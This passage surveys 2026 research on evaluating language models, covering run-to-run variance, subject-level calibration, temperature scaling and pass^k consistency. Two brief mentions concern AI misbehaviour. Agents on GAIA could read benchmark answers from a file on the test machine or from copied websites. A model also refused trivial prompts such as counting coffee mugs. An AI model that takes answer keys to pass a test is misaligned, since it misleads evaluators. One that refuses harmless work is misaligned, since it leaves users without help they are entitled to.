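Detecting a 2-point difference with the same 80% chance requires a standard error of at most 0.02/2.8, or 0.71 points, so V + 0.121/K can't exceed 0.0255. If the two models have almost the same strengths and V is close to zero, five attempts per task are enough, as before. If V is 0.02, the comparison needs 22 attempts per task, and if V is more than 0.0255, no number of attempts is enough.

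The only solution then is to use more tasks. Wang's rule of thumb is that the total variance of a paired difference is about a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. That gives 0.232 here, and subtracting the rerun noise of 0.121 leaves a V of about 0.11. For two such models, detecting a 2-point difference that holds beyond the benchmark would take about 2,200 tasks, even with unlimited attempts at each.

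## Is a model that is calibrated in one subject calibrated in another?

A model that is calibrated in one subject is often poorly calibrated in another. A model can be overconfident in history and underconfident in grammar, and a test that mixes the two can make it look well calibrated in both.

### How opposite errors cancel

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions about history and 100 about grammar, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It answers 70 of the history questions and 90 of the grammar questions correctly.

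| Subject | Answers | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 100 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Grammar | 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Both together | 200 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

All 200 answers have the same confidence, so they go into the same bin when an evaluator pools them. Accuracy in that bin is 0.8, which matches the confidence, so the pooled ECE is zero. Pooling can hide errors in this way, but with the same bins, the pooled ECE is never higher than the average of the subjects' own ECEs, weighted by their numbers of answers. Errors cancel only within a bin, so if the model were overconfident at 0.9 in history and underconfident at 0.6 in grammar, both errors would count towards the pooled ECE.

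The Brier score doesn't reveal the problem either, because in the example it is 0.16, the same as the expected score of a model that really has a 0.8 chance of answering each question correctly.

To split answers by subject, an evaluator must first decide which subjects matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) instead trained a program to find groups of inputs with similar calibration errors. In an artificial test, they made the confidence too high in one cluster of inputs, too low in another and correct in a third. The ordinary reliability diagram was close to the diagonal, but the program's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. They also applied the program to 12 language models on four benchmarks. Some models were mostly overconfident or mostly underconfident throughout a benchmark, while others were overconfident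 on some groups of inputs and underconfident on others.

Forecasts about AI agents can also be better calibrated overall than within some groups. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a program that predicts from an agent's early steps whether the agent will succeed or fail. After a correction for how common each outcome was, the pooled gap between forecast and outcome was 0.017 for success and 0.042 for failure. In three of the pooled groups, the gap was between 0.105 and 0.142.

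### Errors by task and by language

In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) used a test of European languages to measure how much calibration error pooling hides. Zuse is a family of decision models, which give a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 87.5% and a pooled ECE of 0.016 on 20,044 items from 11 sources in 27 languages. When Imam computed the ECE within each source and averaged the results, weighted by number of items, it was 0.035, more than twice as high.

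The ECE of individual sources ranged from 0.007 to 0.091. Zuse was overconfident on a Norwegian quiz (0.091) and on translated exam questions (0.079), but underconfident when judging whether sentences in Nordic languages were acceptable (0.082). The two smaller Zuse models erred in the same directions.

Language made much less difference. Two of the sources, a reading test and a topic-sorting test, have the same items in 26 of the languages. With 400 items per language, the gap between average confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.015 across languages, compared with the roughly 0.014 that chance alone would produce.

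Imam sells Zuse and used these items when choosing between versions of it, so the scores probably make Zuse look better than it is. But Imam has little reason to exaggerate how much the pooled figure hides. A more important limit is that the comparison covers only languages Zuse was designed for. In a separate test of 210 languages, the largest model's accuracy was about 23 to 25 points lower in languages that are not on its base model's supported list. If its confidence fell by less than that, it would be overconfident in those languages.

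Training can change a model's confidence in languages that the training data doesn't include. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three small models to follow instructions and tested them on the same exam questions in up to 42 languages. With one tuning dataset, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy across the 42 languages rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.051 to 0.317. In Yoruba, which the tuning data didn't include, tuning raised confidence without changing accuracy.

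### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of English questions. The models answered true/false trivia, science trivia, logic problems from a law school admission test and reading questions from a college admission test. They also judged whether given answers were true and predicted how long people would live. Across all the sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right.

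Whether the models were overconfident or underconfident depended on the question set. They tended to be overconfident on the law school problems, where average accuracy was 58.6%, and when judging answers supplied to them. All but Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on the science and reading questions, which were easy for the models. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

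The question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers used the lifespan predictions to isolate the effect of difficulty. They give the model a person's sex and current age, and it predicts the person's age at death and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the true probability, so the measure of difficulty doesn't depend on which questions the models happened to miss.

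| Prediction must be within | Average confidence | True probability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | 24.6 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

The models recognised that the 20-year question was easier, but they didn't adjust enough. Confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82. If confidence rises by b points for each point of accuracy a, starting from a base level $c_0$, then

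$$\text{overconfidence} = (c_0 + b\,a) - a = c_0 - (1-b)\,a$$

When b is less than 1, overconfidence falls as questions get easier and eventually becomes negative. Here b is 46/82, or about 0.56, so confidence rises by only 0.56 points for each extra point of accuracy, and overconfidence falls by 0.44 points. If a model's confidence never changes, b is zero and the effect is as strong as possible. A model that always states 80% is overconfident by 70 points on questions it gets right 10% of the time and underconfident by 10 points on those it gets right 90% of the time.

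Claude Haiku 3 was close to this extreme. It was 79.8% confident on average, and its overconfidence grew by almost exactly one point for each point the best achievable score fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overconfidence grew by only 0.09 points. The two models' predictions were almost equally good, with average true probabilities of 53.0% for Claude Haiku 3 and 53.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Haiku 3 had an ECE of 0.267 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of 0.025. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models, so a model can largely avoid the hard-easy effect.

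Because of this effect, the average overconfidence of 9 points also depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. It would have been lower with more science trivia and higher with more law school problems.

Difficulty doesn't explain every difference between subjects. The largest Zuse model was right on 72.6% of the grammar items and 75.9% of the quiz questions, so the two were about equally hard for it. Yet it was underconfident on grammar and overconfident on the quiz.

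### Finnish health records

Two models can also differ sharply in calibration on the same questions, even when both are highly accurate. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models the complete records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening or treatment. The models answered 1,664 questions about details such as tumour type and past treatment. For the multiple-choice version of the test, the researchers calculated confidence from the token probabilities of each option.

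| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 83.4% | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 98.8% | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.1% | 88.5% | 0.083 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.1% | 96.4% | 0.045 |
| MedGemma 27B | 93.7% | 74.4% | 0.193 |

The numbers of questions that Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 answered correctly differ by about 12. Llama 3.1's ECE is three times Llama 3.3's because Llama 3.1 was underconfident by 12.3 points, while Llama 3.3 was overconfident by only 3.8. If a hospital sent every answer with a confidence below 0.9 to a doctor, the doctor would probably check many of Llama 3.1's correct answers unnecessarily.

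This doesn't mean that Llama 3.3 is better at identifying its own mistakes. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.988 would have produced almost the same ECE, 0.038, and the researchers didn't report AUROC.

When Llama 3.1 answered in its own words, a cancer specialist judged that 48 of its 1,664 answers contained mistakes that could affect a patient's care.

Training a model on medical text doesn't ensure good calibration in medicine. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, had an ECE four times as high as the original model's. Among the 4-billion-parameter versions, however, the medical model was better calibrated. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a medically tuned version on medical terms. The medical version chose the right definition slightly less often (74.1% versus 76.1%) and was more overconfident.

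### Questions about local culture

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions in 11 languages about local history, beliefs, customs and expressions. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources instead of translating them from English. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 67.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 55.1%.

Most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated a confidence above 90%. Even the best calibrated model, GPT-5.2, had an ECE of 0.341, while Qwen3-Next's was 0.682. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported ECE of 0.391 is hard to reconcile with its 67.9% accuracy, because a model that accurate can't be overconfident by more than 32.1 points on average. Either the calibration test used a harder selection of questions, or the model was underconfident on some questions.

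Some of the overconfidence may come from how the researchers selected questions. They gave each candidate question to three models five times, and reviewers could revise or replace it if the models got it right more than three times. This selection lowers accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence, so the hard-easy effect would produce some overconfidence in any subject.

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer to 38.8% of questions and was right on 64.5% of those it did answer. GPT-5.5 declined 1.7% of the time and was right on 56.1% of the rest. On a 100-point scale that penalises both wrong answers and non-answers, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French and 11.3 in Chinese. The score alone doesn't show whether it usually answered wrongly in Chinese or usually declined.

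The MSQA study by Chen, Huang and colleagues comes close to measuring accuracy, calibration and run-to-run variability together for recent models. They averaged accuracy over five runs and, in a separate experiment, sampled up to 32 answers per question. Scoring each question by its best answer gave a much higher result than scoring it by its worst, so many questions had both right and wrong answers among the samples. But the study reports ECE only for all 11 languages combined, so its results can't show whether a model is least consistent in the languages where it is most overconfident.

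None of the other studies reports all three measures by subject for one model either. Imam breaks down accuracy and ECE by source, but Zuse's probabilities come from a single pass, without repeated sampling of answers. Saukkoriipi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 so that every rerun would give the same answer.

### Correcting confidence with a temperature

If a model is consistently overconfident, an evaluator can correct its confidence without retraining it. The usual method is temperature scaling, which uses the same formula as the temperature setting for choosing tokens but changes only the reported confidence. The model gives each option k a score $z_k$, and the corrected probability is

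$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The option with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The evaluator chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers.

With two options, dividing the scores by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. At T = 2, the odds become √4 to 1, or 2 to 1, which is a confidence of 0.67.

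In the history and grammar example, the best temperature is about 1.64 for history, which lowers confidence from 0.8 to 0.7, and about 0.63 for grammar, which raises it from 0.8 to 0.9. If the evaluator fits the temperature on history and applies it to grammar, grammar confidence falls to 0.7, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.10 to 0.20. If the evaluator fits one temperature on both subjects together, the best value is 1, which leaves confidence unchanged in both.

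Zuse has the same problem with real data. Imam found that the best temperature for each source ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5. On a two-option question, these extremes would turn a confidence of 0.8 into 0.996 or 0.64. Zuse's single temperature reduced the error on seven of the 11 sources.

Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, show how a correction can improve the pooled figure while making some subjects worse. Their models also choose between fixed options, and the test has 307,900 questions in Chinese. These are the ECEs of the smallest model before and after dividing its scores by a temperature of 1.108:

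| Subject | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Medicine | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Law | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| Finance | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| All pooled | 0.011 | 0.003 |

Before the correction, the model was overconfident by 3.0 points on general questions and had almost no average error in medicine. The correction reduced overconfidence on general questions to 1.4 points but made the model underconfident by 1.1 points in medicine and 2.0 points in finance. These opposite errors cancelled when the subjects were pooled, so the pooled ECE is lower than the ECE of any single subject.

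These are small errors, and the harm wasn't universal. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the correction improved all four subjects.

### Different corrections for Arabic and English

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) fitted a separate temperature for each language. It tested two models of about seven billion parameters each, the general model Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-adapted Jais, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions.

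| Model and language | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE before | Fitted temperature | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 94.8% | 0.386 | 8.7 | 0.068 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 91.6% | 0.486 | 10.9 | 0.035 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 61.1% | 0.242 | 3.4 | 0.042 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 61.8% | 0.309 | 5.7 | 0.042 |

Both models needed a stronger correction in Arabic than in English. Their accuracy was lower in Arabic but their confidence hardly changed, as in the hard-easy effect. The Arabic questions aren't translations of the English ones and cover different subjects, so the difference may have little to do with language.

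For Jais in Arabic, 98% of the corrected confidences were close to either 0.27 or 0.33, so a user can learn little from them about which answers to trust, even though the ECE is low. Jais's AUROC was only 0.579, compared with 0.734 for Qwen in English.

### When a correction carries over

Mariya didn't test the temperature fitted for either language on the other language. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) warns that fitted temperatures generalise poorly and that each dataset needs its own. It proposes training the model and the temperature together, in the hope that one temperature will then work across more datasets.

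A correction can fail even when the subject stays the same. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested chest X-ray models on one collection of images with temperatures fitted on another. ECE didn't improve consistently. The average confidence in wrong answers rose in all four settings, because the fitted temperatures were below 1 and made the models more confident.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, had more success. They used Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of a confidence by one fitted number and adds another. They fitted it on one of three question sets and applied it to the other two, then had a language model reword each answer to express the corrected confidence. They measured calibration from how confident the reworded answers sounded. Averaged over five models, calibration error fell by between 12% and 62%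 for every pair of question sets and every source of confidence they tried.

Their explanation is that a correction carries over when the model errs in the same direction on both sets. A correction fitted to overconfident answers lowers confidence, which helps wherever the model is overconfident, although the size of the reduction may be wrong. By this reasoning, Qwen's English temperature of 8.7 would probably remove much of its overconfidence in Arabic, where the best value was 10.9. Zuse's quiz and grammar errors go in opposite directions, so a correction for one makes the other worse.

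Confidence estimates read from a model's internal activations can also be unreliable when the subject changes. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained predictors on these activations. The predictors transferred between datasets that required similar reasoning, but gave inconsistent results between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

Yan and Guo recommend a separate temperature for each subject, which requires identifying the subject of every question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's program doesn't need subject labels, because it adjusts the model's confidence in each answer according to the errors on similar questions. Where a model's errors varied most between kinds of question, this reduced the error on the worst kinds more than temperature scaling did. It still needs enough similar questions with known answers, so it can't correct a model's confidence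 in an untested subject.

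## Do more accurate models also become more consistent and better calibrated?

Newer models get more answers right, which leaves them less room to be overconfident or to vary between runs, so some improvement in calibration and consistency is automatic. To find out whether models have improved beyond that, we have to compare their calibration and consistency with what their accuracy alone would produce.

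### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research, files and multi-step reasoning, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys other researchers had verified. The researchers planned to run every task five times. After each attempt, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

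The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data that tools returned. They combined the results into an overall reliability score, which averages three parts:

- consistency, which covers outcomes, the sequence of actions and the resources used
- predictability, which is 1 minus the Brier score
- robustness, which is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps under the changed conditions

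Reliability rose much less than accuracy over the 24 months. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench because its agents have a fixed set of tools, while GAIA's agents work on the open web.

The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the two scores have different amounts of room to improve. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, gives accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 on it, so that third can barely rise. Predictability depends on the Brier score, which usually improves when accuracy does, so the overall reliability score isn't independent of accuracy.

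Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Outcome consistency didn't improve reliably on both benchmarks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents were also more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them.

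A difference in temperature settings could have hidden some progress. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't let users choose it and ran at their defaults. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so they may have sampled tokens randomly while older ones didn't. The effect was probably small, since setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation between runs of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents.

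The dashboard now includes results from the final version of the study, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two new Gemini models. All of them were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. While preparing this version, the Princeton University team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and blocked access to both.

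### What the consistency score rewards

The outcome consistency score for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. If p is the true success rate and the agent makes K independent attempts, the average score is

$$(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

The second term is an upward bias. A task that the agent solves half the time should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average. The closest possible split, 3–2, scores 0.04, and one time in 16 all five runs agree by chance, scoring 1. Over three runs, the average for such a task is 0.33. If C is the measured score, (KC − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias, so 0.60 over five runs becomes 0.50.

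The first version of the study had a larger error in the other direction. Its formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five attempts scored the same as an even split. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a newsletter post by members of the team, reported consistency scores of 30% to 75% using that formula. The corrected dashboard shows scores of 55% to 87%. Some of that rise comes from newer models, but the 30% figure should no longer be quoted.

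An agent that repeatedly fails a task counts as consistent, so even the agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80 on the dashboard, compared with 0.55 for an agent with 50.3% accuracy and 0.85 for the agent with 80.0%. Repeated failure could be a simpler explanation for some of the consistency of smaller models than how many solutions they know. It also fits the GAIA results, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks because they nearly always failed them.

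The dashboard gives detailed τ-bench results for individual models. The table uses results from Princeton University's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| ECE | 0.671 | 0.272 | 0.110 |
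| AUROC | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |

These figures match three runs per task, although the protocol specifies five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 attempts (three at each of 26 tasks), and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five at each task) gives the same percentage. With three runs, a task scores 1 for consistency if all the results agree and one ninth if they don't. The consistency scores therefore correspond to mixed results on seven tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5, so the difference in consistency between the two GPT models comes from one task.

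GPT-5.5 had less room for mixed results than GPT-5.2, because its accuracy was further from 50%. We can use the variance identity to adjust for this by measuring rerun noise as a share of total variance. That share is about 55% for Claude 3 Haiku, 32% for GPT-5.2 and 39% for GPT-5.5, though there are too few tasks to distinguish the last two. GPT-5.5 solves far more tasks than GPT-5.2, but these results don't show that it is more consistent after adjusting for accuracy.

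### Confidence stayed high while accuracy rose

The same table suggests that calibration improved so much because accuracy rose while average confidence barely changed. Rabanser and colleagues found that all the agents they tested were overconfident on τ-bench. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. This comes to about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5. If a model is underconfident in some bins, its true average confidence is a little lower.

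ECE fell from 0.671 to 0.110 with almost no change in average confidence. The models still rated success as likely, and those ratings became more accurate as the models succeeded more often. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers have become better at reducing overconfidence in training, which may be true of some models but isn't needed to explain this improvement.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain calibration. Two agents on the dashboard have accuracies of 50.3% and 52.8%, but their ECEs are 0.26 and 0.39. Two others have accuracies of 46.7% and 44.2%, with ECEs of 0.23 and 0.41. Models with similar abilities therefore differ in how much confidence they express. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was particularly well calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. Higher accuracy alone can't make a model underconfident unless its confidence was already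 lower than that of the other models.

A user who wants to know which results to check needs discrimination more than calibration. GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.720 on τ-bench is better than GPT-5.2's 0.567, though with 78 attempts each, the difference could be partly chance. On the dashboard's overall table, the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has an AUROC of only 0.54, so its confidence barely helps identify the one task in five that it fails. The agent with the best AUROC, 0.75, has an accuracy of 74.6%.

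Discrimination may be harder to improve because it requires a model to recognise something about the particular task or attempt. Rabanser and colleagues point out that τ-bench agents get feedback from a simulated customer, whose reactions may reveal that something has gone wrong. An agent that finds a plausible but wrong answer on the web gets no such feedback.

### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

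The newest models in the Princeton study are a generation old. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested later ones in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of questions that most people can answer. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

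They started from failures that people had shared on social media, sorted the skills involved into 23 categories, and wrote new prompts for each. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four attempts. The prompt also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a strong model to get wrong. They then wrote four variants of each prompt that tested the same skill, sometimes with a different correct answer, and kept only the variants that some model also failed.

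Four people tried each original prompt, and the researchers removed the prompt's whole family if fewer than three people solved it. They also removed families with ambiguous questions or wrong answers, then dropped one variant from each remaining family. This left 136 families of four prompts, or 544 prompts in 20 categories. People working alone and without tools had answered 90.8% of the remaining original prompts correctly.

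Eighteen models attempted every prompt six times, also without tools. The table gives results for the most accurate model, a large model from another company, and a small model. "All 16 correct" means four correct attempts at each of the four prompts in a family.

| Model | Accuracy | pass^4 | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
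| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The last column makes all three models look less consistent than they are. GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops only 0.3 points, to 97.5%, when it has to answer the same prompt correctly four times. It drops another 5.1 points, to 92.4%, when it has to do this for all four prompts in a family. If results on different prompts were independent, a model with a pass^4 of 97.5% would pass all four prompts in about 90% of families, slightly less than the 92.4% observed.

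Most of its failures also recurred on the same prompts. Its pass@4 was 97.9%, almost the same as its accuracy. These figures fit a model that fails about 11 of the 544 prompts every time and gets nearly all the others right every time. That is close to model A, which always solves the same items and always fails the rest.

Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall in the last column comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from prompts with mixed results. Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail for lack of ability, since nearly every model solved nearly every family at least once. But a model counts as able to solve a family if it gives just one correct answer in 16 attempts at four prompts, so it could fail three of the prompts every time and still qualify.

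The failures also cluster on particular prompts. In one spatial family of four prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. It accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three combined. The researchers had checked it for ambiguity and found none. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one prompt.

Some of the failures were refusals rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of attempts, and without those refusals it would have got all 16 correct in 67.4% of families instead of 63.0%. The benchmark rightly treats a refusal to count coffee mugs as a failure, but a user would notice a refusal more easily than a wrong number.

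### Steadier than their accuracy predicts?

GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^4 couldn't have been very low, because its accuracy was so high. To take this into account, we can compare each model's pass^4 with the limits set by its accuracy, which are a for a model like A and a⁴ for one like B, with the same chance on every prompt. The share of the possible loss that a model actually suffers is

$$\frac{a-\text{pass\^{}}4}{a-a^4}$$

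This is 0 for A and 1 for B. For GPT-6 Luna, a is 0.748 and a⁴ is 0.313, so it could lose up to 43.5 points. It lost 13.9 points, or 32% of that maximum.

The benchmark's results for successive OpenAI and Anthropic models show how this share has changed:

| Model | Accuracy | pass^4 | Share of possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 79.2% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 81.9% | 18% |
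| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3% | 62.0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.3% | 76.8% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 15% |

Accuracy and pass^4 rose in every generation, but the points lost to repetition, as a share of the possible loss, showed no clear trend before GPT-6.2 Astra. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, accuracy rose by 12 points, and the points lost to repetition fell from 5.3 to 1.9. Users benefit from that drop, but the increase in accuracy would have produced a slightly larger one if the pattern of errors had not otherwise changed.

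GPT-6.2 Astra does seem to be different, although its 5% share depends on only a few prompts. The two least accurate models in the main comparison, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had shares of 32% and 35%. The 15 models in between had accuracies from about 84% to 97% and shares from 11% to 23%, and the more accurate ones didn't consistently have lower shares. Over most of the range, accuracy predicts little about this share, although the weakest models were less steady than their accuracy required and the best model was steadier.

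The researchers selected prompts based partly on failures by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the benchmark probably understates those models' accuracy and exaggerates the progress since. They also left out prompts that every model on the panel answered correctly each time, which makes the absolute figures pessimistic for everyday use.

### More reasoning, steadier answers

A model's consistency also depends on how long it reasons. Developers let users choose a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model writes to itself before answering. Moving GPT-6.2 Astra from its highest tested setting to the low setting reduced its average reasoning from 204 tokens per prompt to 14 and its accuracy from 97.8% to 94.9%.

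With less reasoning, the same model became much more like B. It still solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four attempts (pass@4), but the share it solved in all four (pass^4) fell from 97.5% to 90.7%. The share of the possible loss rose from 5% to 30%.

The next table gives, for each category, the percentage of families with all 16 attempts correct. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna ran at their highest tested settings.

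| Category | Families | GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | GPT-6.2 Astra, low | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and symbols | 40 | 98.3% | 57.2% | 75.2% | 30.0% |
| Reasoning and language | 18 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| Space and position | 27 | 90.1% | 72.3% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Vision | 51 | 90.2% | 83.7% | 51.5% | 21.3% |

More reasoning helped GPT-6.2 Astra most with tasks such as rearranging letters or following a formatting rule, where writing out the steps prevents mistakes. It helped less when the model had to interpret an image correctly. Across all 18 models, higher effort raised scores by an average of 26 to 29 points for following constraints, applying symbolic rules and manipulating sequences, but by only 2 points for counting objects in pictures. A model that misreads an image can reason at length from the wrong observation. About 73% of the wrong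 answers came from errors in visual perception.

The effort setting also affects some models much more than others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 attempts correct in 67.6% of families at its highest setting and 35.3% at low. For Claude Opus 5.5 the figures were 63.0% and 61.1%, and Gemini 4 Neon did no worse at low. Changing the effort setting can therefore matter more than changing the model. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort got all 16 correct in 74.3% of families, while the older GPT-6 Astra did so in 83.4% at its highest setting and 80.9% at low.

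Kelly and colleagues didn't ask the models how confident they were, so the benchmark can't show whether the more consistent models are also better calibrated. They did check wrong answers for expressions of doubt, and found that Anthropic's models hedged on 39% of the prompts they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Hedging is useful only if it is rarer in correct answers, which the researchers didn't label for hedging.

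### Small models that can do the work but not every time

The Princeton study found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The researchers work at Postman, which makes tools for working with APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to each other. Each task begins with a failed request, for example because a login has expired, and the agent must fix the problem and deliver a result. Some tasks require up to 20 dependent steps. Nineteen models attempted all 467 tasks five times at temperature 1.

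The models solved similar shares of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), from 85.4% to 92.3%. Their accuracy varied more, spanning 20.5 points, and the share of tasks they solved on all five attempts (pass^5) spanned 44 points, from 42.2% to 86.1%. Wan and colleagues estimate that chance alone would produce a range of about seven points in pass^5 among equally good models, or somewhat more because groups of tasks share the same simulated system.

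The frontier models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 points between accuracy and pass^5, while GPT-5 mini lost 14.6 and GPT-5.4 mini lost 26.3. High accuracy limits the possible loss, but this explains only part of the difference. A model like B with GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy of 68.5% would lose 53 points, so GPT-5.4 mini lost about half of the maximum possible. GPT-5 mini lost about 31% of its maximum, and the frontier models lost only 5% to 11% of theirs.

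The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ in difficulty. A small model fails many GAIA tasks every time, and the Princeton score counts that as consistency. In *APIFlow-Bench*, even the weakest model could solve most tasks on at least one of five attempts, so it mostly failed tasks that it had solved on another attempt. A small model is therefore likely to be consistent on tasks that are far too hard for it and inconsistent on tasks that it can only just do. A company that wants to replace a large model with a cheaper one is usually considering tasks that the cheaper model can only just do.

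Among the stronger models, accuracy still doesn't perfectly predict consistency. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest pass@5 of any model, 92.3%, and its accuracy of 88.4% was almost the same as Claude Opus 4.8's 88.6%. But its drop from accuracy to pass^5 ranked only in the middle.

Some of the frontier models' steadiness may also come from faults in the benchmark. On 18 of the 467 tasks, every model failed every attempt. The automatic check for each of these tasks required steps that the instructions didn't mention, although a reference solution does pass. These failures lower accuracy without adding rerun noise, which makes a strong model look more like A.

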